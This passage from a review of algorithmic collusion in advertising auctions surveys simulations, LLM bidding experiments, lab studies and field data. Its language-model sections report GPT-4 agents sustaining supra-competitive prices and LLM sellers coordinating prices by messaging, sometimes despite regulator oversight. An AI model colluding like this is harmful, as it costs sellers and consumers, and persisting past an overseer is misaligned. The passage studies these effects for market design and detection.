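This pattern arises because the bidding formulas are the same under both payment rules. With a loose budget, μ falls towards zero and a profit-maximiser bids almost its full value. That is sensible in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction it leaves the winner with almost no profit. When budgets are tight, or bidders aim to spend their whole budget, the seller collects roughly the same amount under either rule.

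The first-price advantage in these experiments comes mainly from software that doesn't shade its bids when it has to pay them, so it is weak evidence about budgets in general. Software designed for first-price auctions would lower its bids both to make the budget last and to keep a profit on each purchase.

Paes Leme and colleagues predicted in 2024 that budget-pacing bidders would gradually lower their bids from one campaign to the next. Rawat also tested for this and found that bids barely moved relative to values, so these simulations show no sign of pacing algorithms drifting towards lower prices.

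### Maximising return on investment

Advertisers often hire a specialist company to bid for them and give it a fixed budget. They do not expect any of the money back, so they may judge the company by its return on investment, or profit per dollar spent. This goal can make bidders in first-price auctions bid much lower than they would to maximise profit. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner calculate how much lower in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*.

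Their bidders calculate the return separately for each auction and maximise its average:

return = (value − price) ÷ price if the bidder wins, and 0 if it loses

Truthful bidding is still weakly dominant for these bidders in a second-price auction. Vickrey's argument applies to them because a purchase has a positive return exactly when it makes a profit.

The argument that truthful bidding is dominant fails if the advertiser instead measures return on investment as total profit divided by total spending over the whole campaign. Suppose Anna can buy two items, each worth 10 to her, at prices of 2 and 8. If she bids truthfully, she buys both, spends 10 and makes a profit of 10, a return of 1. If she bids 5, she buys only the cheaper item and makes a profit of 8 on spending of 2, a return of 4. Buying the more expensive item adds 2 to her profit but lowers her overall return.

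Under the first-price rule, Bichler and colleagues' bidders have a strong incentive to shade. If the item is worth 0.80 and Anna wins with a bid of 0.20 instead of 0.40, her profit rises only from 0.40 to 0.60, but her return rises from 1 to 3. That makes it worth accepting a lower chance of winning. For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of r, the equilibrium bid is

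bid = v ÷ (1 + ln(v/r))

With a reserve of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 0.80 bids 0.21, whereas one who maximises profit would bid 0.40. The reserve must be above zero because the return would otherwise grow without limit as the price approached zero.

The authors' formulas give these average revenues at a reserve of 0.05:

| Bidders | Second-price | First-price | First-price shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
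| 2 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 6% |

With two bidders, the first-price shortfall is an equilibrium, although it could easily look like collusion. The first-price rule also earned less when only one bidder maximised its return and the other maximised profit, but the difference was smaller. The shortfall shrinks as the number of bidders grows, so it should matter most to sellers who attract few bidders.

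Bichler and colleagues then tested whether learning algorithms reach this equilibrium. Three return-maximising bidders took part in 10 million auctions, receiving new values each time and feedback on their own results. They used ε-greedy exploration (picking a random bid with a small probability), Thompson sampling or Exp3, and kept separate estimates for each possible value. All three algorithms learned to bid close to the equilibrium under the first-price rule and did not systematically suppress their bids. The results were similar when bidders with different algorithms competed.

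The authors used three bidders because, with two, the equilibrium in this simulated market is for both to bid the reserve price, whatever the item is worth to them. Bids move in steps of 0.05. If both bid 0.05 for an item worth 1, each wins half the time, for an average return of 9.5. A bidder who raises its bid to 0.10 wins every time, but its return falls to 9. Bidding the reserve price is also the most extreme form of collusion, so a seller could not tell from the bids alone whether two bidders were competing or colluding.

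Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. Their bidders know what each item is worth, and the number of rivals and the distribution of values never change. In practice, advertisers have to estimate an advertisement's value from incomplete data, and rivals come and go. Bichler and colleagues show that low first-price revenue is not enough to prove algorithmic collusion, but they do not conclude that such collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets.

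### Bidders that use neural networks

The Q-learners described above store their estimates in a table, which soon becomes too large if an algorithm tracks many past bids or chooses among many possible bids. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Rawat did not test such bidders, and there seems to be little published evidence on them in second-price auctions. Decarolis and colleagues simulated neural-network bidders that paid about the competitive price in a second-price auction for one advertising slot, but those bidders also had full feedback.

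*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) adds evidence from related markets by simulating electricity markets in which reinforcement learning algorithms choose the participants' bids. The algorithms learned to sustain outcomes above the competitive level, especially when network limits were binding, and these outcomes met several of the study's criteria for tacit collusion. The paper presents this as a reason for more research, not as conclusive evidence.

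Neural networks may also be better than Q-learners at learning punishments that deter deviations. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies two sellers that use soft actor-critic algorithms, a type of deep reinforcement learning in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. The sellers see only market prices and their own profits. They can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of the simulations the punishments they learned made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, by contrast, Q-learners reacted to price cuts, but some deviations remained profitable.

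Frick's result comes from a pricing market, so it does not show how such algorithms would bid in an auction. But if bidders can learn effective punishments, the theory of repeated auctions becomes more relevant, including its finding that bidders need very little patience to take turns under the second-price rule.

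## Experiments with language models and with people

The algorithms in the simulations could learn how a payment rule works only from what their bids earned. People and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the rule first. A bidder that understands Vickrey's argument could bid truthfully in its first auction, without needing the evidence that a losing second-price bidder often lacks.

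### Two language models in a first-price auction

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of bidders run by GPT-4, a 2023 model, into a first-price market modelled on Banchio and Skrzypacz's. Both bidders placed the same value on the item, and that value stayed fixed for 300 auctions. After each auction, a bidder learned whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. Its next prompt contained its results from the last 100 auctions and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round.

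Fish and colleagues told each bidder to seek the highest long-run profit and encouraged it to try many strategies. In one version of the instructions, they added that a winner who bids less pays less and so earns more, and in the other, that a higher bid is more likely to win. They ran each version 12 times, always giving both bidders the same one.

Each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction with the reminder about low payments and 0.6% with the reminder about winning. The seller receives whatever the bidders do not keep, so it collected about 77% of the value in the first case and 99% in the second. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners paid about 90% when they had full feedback, which GPT-4 also had here, and 24% when they saw only their own results. Changing a single phrase in the prompt therefore moved revenue from well below the comparable Q-learning result to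 above it.

GPT-4 may have bid low because of the hint that low bids are profitable, rather than in response to its rival. Fish and colleagues studied the causes of such behavior only in their main experiment, in which GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers and kept them above the competitive level. The prompt's wording mattered there too, though GPT-4 probably learned nothing new from it. When asked whether undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, the sellers said yes 20 times out of 20 with each prompt.

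The prompt that led to higher prices also led GPT-4 to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the prices, the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with a passage warning against price wars, taken from another run. The prices that followed were substantially higher. The sellers also tended to respond to a low price with low prices for several periods. As with Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, that reaction does not prove that undercutting was unprofitable.

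In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive price of 1.47 and close to the monopoly price of 1.92.

Users might undo such collusion by choosing their instructions selfishly. When two GPT-4 sellers had different prompts, the one with the reminder about undercutting earned more. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studied this kind of choice in repeated pricing games. The players chose among pretrained strategies and ways of adapting them during play. When the sellers had equal costs, strategies based on language models and those based on Q-learning each had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. So selfish choice does not always restore competition, at least in pricing.

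### Which models bid their value?

Most of the evidence on language models in second-price auctions comes from single auctions, where bidders can't reward or punish each other in a later one. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models under both rules. Each auction had three bidders run by the same model, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 49. The prompt explained the rule and asked for the bid with the highest expected profit.

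The table shows how often the models bid within 2% of their value under the second-price rule, and whether their other bids were too high or too low. The last two columns give the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The theoretical bid is the full value under the second-price rule and two-thirds of the value under the first-price rule.

| Model | Second-price bids within 2% of value | Underbids among the rest | Second-price error | First-price error |
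|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 100% (one bid) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 100% | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 81% | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 33% | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 94% | 54.9% | 38.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes under both rules. Llama-3-8B, a small model, did badly under both. The other three came much closer to the theoretical bid in second-price auctions, but most of GPT-4o's remaining errors and all of Gemini's were underbids.

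The models' written plans give some idea of why. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had each model write a short plan before it bid, and analysed thousands of these plans. GPT-4o planned to bid below value 66% of the time in first-price auctions and 68% of the time in second-price auctions. Its bids averaged 82% of value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price auctions. It seems to have used nearly the same approach in both, so it shaded its bids too little in the first-price auctions and too much in the second-price ones.

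Habits like this affect the seller's revenue even if nobody colludes. Suppose three bidders with values between 0 and 49 all bid these fractions of their value. The highest of three values averages 36.75 and the second-highest averages 24.5, so the seller would earn

0.82 × 36.75 = 30.1 under the first-price rule

0.88 × 24.5 = 21.6 under the second-price rule

In equilibrium, the seller would earn 24.5 under either format. It earns less in the second-price auction because GPT-4o underbids, but the underbidding comes from neither learning nor coordination. More competition would not remove it, because every bidder using the model makes the same mistake. In the theorems on regret-minimising bidders, the loser underbids because it never learns from its results that a higher bid is better. GPT-4o's underbidding in single auctions therefore does not confirm those theorems, even though it also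 lowers the price.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the errors by adding a few lines to the rules. Across four older models, second-price bids were 3.20 away from value on average. Explaining what happens if the bidder wins or loses reduced this gap to 1.29. Stating instead that the bid determines whether you win, but not what you pay, reduced it to 1.95. Asking the models to think about what the other bidders would do increased it to 3.93, perhaps because this encouraged them to treat the auction like a first-price one.

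Zhu and colleagues also tested four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even under the standard description, their bids differed from their values by only 0.03 on average. GPT-5 always bid its value, and 55% of its plans included a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant.

Bidders that read the rules can also be misled by their wording, unlike bidders that learn only from payoffs. In one version, Zhu and colleagues described the highest rival bid as the bidder's "price to win" and left out the words "second-highest". The auction was the same, but Claude Sonnet 5 often derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two-thirds of its value. Its average error rose from zero to 8.7. GPT-5 was unaffected. A Q-learner would also have been unaffected, because the new description did not change what each bid earned.

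### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared collusion between language models in repeated first-price and second-price auctions. Shah and colleagues came closest, in a side experiment that ran GPT-4o for 15 rounds under each rule. The bidders received new values in every round and could see all earlier bids. Their average error in second-price auctions was 12.8% in the first five rounds and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In first-price auctions, it was 25.2% in both periods.

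GPT-4o therefore did not learn to bid truthfully from experience. The experiment provides little evidence about collusion, because it measured how far bids were from the theoretical bid, not whether they fell together. Bidders also had little opportunity to establish a pattern in fifteen rounds with changing values.

The success of newer models in single auctions also does not show whether they would collude in repeated ones. Bidders who understand Vickrey's proof could still take turns winning over many auctions, which requires hardly any patience under the second-price rule. Fish and colleagues' bidders had a record of past auctions and instructions to maximise long-run profit, both of which would help bidders take turns. A test would need to give capable models the same fixed values, history and instructions under both rules, and check whether they take turns as well as whether they bid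 low.

### People bid too high

Laboratory experiments with people began decades earlier. The experimenter assigns each participant a value for the item and pays them according to their profit, so the experimenter knows the best bid. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin (1993) that Shah and colleagues use as a benchmark, 67% of second-price bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below it. Participants knew the rule, but most did not find the dominant strategy.

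People's most common mistake, bidding too high, thus benefits the seller, while most of the language models that erred bid too low. Payoffs cannot easily explain the difference. In the earlier example where Anna's value was 0.8, bidding 0.7 cost her only 0.005 per auction. Bidding 0.9 would cost her the same amount, because she would sometimes pay more than the item was worth to her. Her results give her equally weak reasons to correct either mistake, so these tendencies must come from how people and models understand the rule or from their experience elsewhere.

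This limits what we can infer about bidding algorithms from human experiments. The experiments show that a dominant strategy can be hard to find. But there is no reason to expect an algorithm that starts with no assumptions about auctions to overbid as people tend to, so a seller cannot count on the extra revenue from overbidding.

People also deviate from theory in first-price auctions, where they typically bid above the equilibrium. Shah and colleagues estimate from Kagel and Levin's published averages that people's errors were 24.8% of the average theoretical bid in first-price auctions and 5.6% in second-price auctions. So the second-price rule makes bidding easier for people, as it does for most of the models.

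### A rising price makes the best bid easier to see

The same people bid more accurately if the price rises on a screen and they only have to decide when to drop out. In this clock format, the last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out, as in a sealed second-price auction. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explained why the clock should be easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder might depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

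Suppose Anna's value is 10. In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding 10 is to lose and earn nothing, while the best result of bidding 7 is to win for almost nothing and earn nearly 10. Bidding 10 is never worse than bidding 7 against any particular rival bid, but Anna has to compare the two case by case to see this. In a clock auction, once the price reaches 7, dropping out earns her nothing and staying in until 10 earns her at least nothing, so she does not need to think about what her rivals might do.

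In Li's experiment, as Shah and colleagues summarise it, about 50% of bids in the sealed-bid auction were truthful and about 40% were too high. In the clock auction, about 67% were truthful and 18% were too high. Bidders' values in this experiment were partly correlated, so these shares are not directly comparable with Kagel and Levin's.

The clock also helped the four older language models that Zhu and colleagues tested. The clock did not reveal when rivals dropped out, so the models received no extra information. The table shows how far their average bid was from their value, on the same 0-to-49 scale.

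| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) found that people bid more truthfully even when the experimenter merely describes a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction in which each bidder automatically drops out at their bid. When Shah and colleagues gave language models the same description, the share of bids within 2% of value rose from 28% to 45% for GPT-4o but fell from 62% to 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

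A clock should help an algorithm that learns only from payoffs much less, because it changes how the choice is presented but not what each option earns. If Anna's software always stays in until the price passes Ben's value, his software earns nothing at whatever price it drops out, just as it would with any losing sealed bid. This follows from the payoffs alone, and the experiments with people and language models did not test it.

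### Collusion in the laboratory

Cartel theory predicts that bidders will find it harder to collude under the first-price rule. Laboratory experiments in which people can talk to each other have given this prediction little support.

Agranov and Yariv (2018), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, let people communicate before single first-price and second-price auctions. In some versions, bidders could also pay each other, but promises were never binding. Communication alone lowered prices by a limited amount. When bidders could also make payments, more than 70% of the auctions ended with a price close to the minimum. The effects were similar in both auction formats, and repeated auctions generally produced less collusion.

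A purely selfish bidder in a first-price auction would promise to stay out and then outbid the partner. The survival of so many arrangements suggests that people often keep promises nobody can enforce. An algorithm that learns from payoffs has no such tendency, so the experiment is poor evidence that first-price auctions are as vulnerable to software as second-price auctions are. The effect of payments is more similar for people and software. Kolumbus and colleagues showed that learning agents can also leave the seller with very little under either auction rule, without relying on promises, once their users let them pay one another.

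Even failed attempts to collude can cost the seller money in a first-price auction. In *Collusion and Information Revelation in Auctions*, Llorente-Saguer and Zultan (2017) tested a setting where theory predicts no collusion under the first-price rule. They found no less collusion there than under the second-price rule. When negotiations broke down, the information bidders had revealed to each other distorted their first-price bids, which reduced revenue and efficiency. A failed negotiation should matter less in a second-price auction, because learning about a rival's value does not change a bidder's dominant bid.

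This problem depends on bidders exchanging information before they bid. Algorithms that see only their own payoffs cannot do that, but language models can if their users connect them. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes simulated markets where buyers and sellers both made offers and language models acted as the sellers. The sellers coordinated on high prices more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight by a regulator could reduce the coordination, but it could persist when the sellers were also under urgent pressure. Sellers that coordinated more than others often earned less in total, so being able to communicate did not guarantee profitable collusion.

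## Data from auctions in use

Unlike laboratory experimenters, researchers who study real auctions see the bids but not the bidders' values. They can measure what happened to bids and prices when an exchange changed its payment rule, and whether advertisers adjust their bids as a learning algorithm would. Showing that low bids are collusive is much harder.

### Google's switch in 2019

Google announced in March 2019 that Ad Manager would move to first-price auctions, and made the change between July and December. Cox (2019) explained in *Simplifying programmatic* that the change applied only to display and video ads sold through Ad Manager, and would not affect auctions for ads on Google Search or YouTube.

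The old system was more complicated than Vickrey's auction. According to *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager* (Bigler, 2019), Google could run a second-price auction among one group of buyers, then compare the resulting price with other offers in a first-price auction. Publishers, the websites selling the space, also raised their minimum prices when they saw that winners were paying far less than they had bid. Suppose Anna bids her true value of 10 and pays 6. A publisher who notices the gap can set a minimum of 9, and next time she pays 9. Her bid was the best one in the first auction, but it raised her price in the second, so she had a reason to bid below her value even under the second-price rule.

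Google moved 10% of the exchange's traffic to the first-price rule at the end of July and nearly all the rest by early October, keeping up to 3% on the second-price rule until December for comparison (Google, 2019). In *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* (Bigler, 2019), Google described the average effect on publishers' total revenue as "neutral to positive", but it gave no figures and had an interest in reassuring publishers. Some other exchanges reported significant losses after switching, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*.

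Since the switch, Google has told buyers the minimum bid that would have won. This kind of feedback made first-price bids competitive in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. Buyers could already get a similar figure under the old rule, although some chose not to share or receive bid data, and Google planned to make both compulsory. We cannot isolate the effect of this feedback by comparing revenue before and after the switch, because the payment rule changed at the same time and some buyers already had similar information.

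### How bids and prices moved

A switch from second-price to first-price auctions raises prices immediately if advertisers keep bidding the same way. In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021), Goke and colleagues found such a jump by using the fact that publishers switched at different times. Prices returned to their earlier level within about 60 days, and they concluded that bidders had gradually learned to shade their bids.

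In *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) tested that explanation on an unnamed platform that switched in early 2019. They first compared a large American website with sites in countries where the platform had not yet switched. Revenue and prices rose after the change, but within roughly five weeks they returned to about the level expected under the old rule.

They then looked at individual bids. Their sample has 19 million bids for 11 long-running ads, from a month before the switch to three months after it. The table shows averages across the 11 ads, as a percentage of the level in the month before the switch.

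| | First month after | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Price paid per ad shown | 134% | 137% | 134% |
| Auctions won | 211% | 262% | 153% |

Bids fell by only about 5%, but a small reduction could be right if competition was strong. To check, Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated the lowest value that would justify each bid. Suppose Anna's bid of 1.00 wins 30% of the time, and a bid of 0.80 would have won 24% of the time. If the ad space is worth x to her, the higher bid is the better choice only if

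0.30 × (x − 1.00) ≥ 0.24 × (x − 0.80)

This requires x to be at least 1.80. If Anna truthfully bid only 1.20 for the same space under the second-price rule, she is now shading too little.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer estimated the chances of winning from other auctions, no more than a few hours apart, in which the same company made similar bids for the same ad. The lowest values that could justify the new bids averaged about 30% above the old bids, and the gap did not shrink over the three months. At the end, the bids for about three quarters of the ads were still too high.

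So the long-running ads did not cause the fall in prices. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that bidders may have adjusted their bids for newer ads, or that other bidders may have shaded their bids more or left. They chose the 11 ads because these had enough bids to compare, and warn that the ads are not typical of the market.

These results are the opposite of what a seller would expect from Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners. Some of the ads had millions of bids after the switch, more than the simulated bidders needed to settle on low bids. But the companies running the ads had used second-price auctions until then, and may have changed their software very little. The study is good evidence that low bids don't appear automatically in first-price auctions, but we can't infer much from it about what algorithms designed for those auctions would do.

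### Do advertisers bid like learning algorithms?

The theorems on regret-minimising bidders apply to real markets only if advertisers' bids earn nearly as much as the best fixed bid would have. Checking this requires knowing what a click is worth to the advertiser. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) instead works out which values per click would make an advertiser's regret small.

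Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for $100 in a week. A higher fixed bid would have brought 150 clicks for $225, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If a click is worth $3, the advertiser made $200 but could have made $225 with the higher bid. If a click is worth $1, it made nothing but could have made $20 with the lower bid. If a click is worth between $1.50 and $2.50, neither alternative would have made more, so the advertiser has no regret relative to them.

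Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine over one week. They picked accounts that changed their bids often, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. Based on the best-fitting estimates of what a click was worth to them, advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below that value. Regret was almost zero for some of the ads in each account. It was higher for most, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the advertiser was still learning.

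Bing used a generalised second-price auction, in which truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy, so bidding below value is not evidence of collusion. The estimates are also partly circular, because the method chooses values that make the advertisers look like good learners. Nisan and Noti tested this method in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) by running their own ad auctions, and found a bias that depended on the type of bidder.

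Predicting future bids is a stricter test, since a wrong model of learning should predict badly. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) uses two weeks of Bing data on thousands of bidders for 13 popular keywords. Its main learning model, a regret-minimising method called online gradient descent, moves the bid a small step in whichever direction would have raised profit in the previous hour. The paper compares this model with a bidder that always switches to the bid that would have been most profitable in the previous hour, and with a statistical model that uses only past bids. The table gives the average prediction error as a percentage of the actual bid. The last column covers days when advertisers bid much more than they had at night.

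| Model | Ordinary periods | Days with higher bids |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps towards higher profit | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest (past bids only) | 10.4% | 20.3% |

The learning model clearly beat the best-reply model, and did better than the statistical model when conditions changed. Its typical error fell from 9.3% to 7.8% when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers also aimed for a certain level of visibility on the page. If advertisers want more than profit from clicks, an estimate of their value that assumes they maximise profit will be wrong.

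These results support the assumption of gradual learning, but they don't show whether losing bidders stop learning, as they do in Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem. The sample includes only advertisers who changed their bids and won the top position at least once. It would exclude a bidder kept out of the top position by a stronger rival for the whole two weeks.

Low regret doesn't rule out low prices either. Hartline describes newer methods for detecting algorithmic collusion from data. They extend Nekipelov and colleagues' approach to cover swap regret and bidders who get only partial feedback. A test for swap regret would detect the pattern of four repeated bids in the first-price auction, even though that pattern leaves no ordinary regret.

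The same test would miss the main problem under the second-price rule. By definition, Ben has neither kind of regret when Anna always bids above his value, even if she pays too little. An authority could therefore clear both algorithms while the seller was losing revenue.

### One company bidding for several advertisers

Only four demand-side platforms, companies that bid on behalf of advertisers, placed the bids for the 11 ads that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied. When two rival advertisers use the same platform, it can coordinate their bids without either bidding algorithm learning anything about the other.

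A company that bids for two clients can act as a bidding ring because it controls both clients' bids. Neither client can cheat on the other, so the first-price rule loses most of its advantage in deterring collusion.

Search auctions give a shared agency more ways to lower prices, because several advertisers win at once and one client's bid can set another's price. Decarolis and colleagues simulated a market where three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1 and compete for two slots, one with five clicks and the other with two. If an agency lowers one client's bid while keeping every client in its usual position, the payment formulas give the following revenues.

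| Agency's clients | Bid it lowers | Generalised second-price revenue | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Top and middle | Middle, to 1.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Top and bottom | Bottom, to 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

In the second row, the agency gains because the top client pays less, at no cost to the middle one.

In the third row, the two auctions reach the same revenue in different ways. Under the VCG rule, the bottom bid directly affects what both winners pay, and the middle advertiser has no reason to change its own bid. Under the generalised second-price rule, the bottom bid directly affects only the middle advertiser's price. But a lower bottom bid makes the second slot cheaper, so the middle advertiser has less reason to compete for the top one. Its competitive bid falls from 1.6 to 1.28, which lowers the top client's price too. The agency can therefore lead an independent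 rival to bid less without communicating with it.

Independent algorithms have to learn to bid low from their own results, while a shared agency can choose low bids deliberately because it benefits from its clients' combined gains. These two causes should also be easier to tell apart in data than most explanations for low bids. If an advertiser's bids fall when it joins an agency that already represents a rival, but not when it joins one that doesn't, coordination is a likely cause.

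Bidders sharing software does not always hurt the seller. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that the auction platform often supplies the bidding agent, and a platform may prefer higher prices. Alcobendas and Zeithammer excluded one large bidder from their study because it belonged to the same corporate group as the exchange and might not have been trying to maximise its own profit.

### Why a low bid is hard to interpret

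An exchange cannot tell from a bid alone whether a bidder is colluding. Suppose Anna bids 5. The item may be worth 5 to her. It may be worth 10, and she may be shading her bid, making a limited budget last, or aiming for a high return on investment. Her software may have stopped learning after a long run of losses, or she may be colluding.

Studies of second-price auctions usually avoid this problem by assuming that bids equal values. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it hides collusion, because a suppressed bid looks like a low value. Alcobendas and Zeithammer rely on this assumption when they use bids from before the switch as their benchmark. If advertisers were already bidding 23% below their values then, perhaps because publishers used high bids to set higher minimum prices, their values would have been 30% above their bids. Most of the apparent overbidding after the switch would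 then disappear.

A seller may also apply a different rule from the one it announces. The trade publication PPC Land describes a complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of charging many advertisers their full bid. According to the complaint, the share of clicks priced this way rose from 4% in autumn 2020 to 79.1% in 2024, after Amazon added what it called soft reserve prices to its auctions, some of which were second-price. If the allegation is right, an algorithm learning from its own results would have had good reason to bid below its value. A researcher who thought the auction was second-price might mistake those bids for a sign of low values or collusion.

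The Amazon case concerns the seller's conduct, and none of these field studies isolates collusion that algorithms learned under a second-price rule. The values that advertisers enter into their bidding software would be the most direct evidence, and a platform that supplies the software may already have them. Even those values could mislead, since Kolumbus and Nisan showed that advertisers in second-price auctions can gain by misreporting their values to their own software.
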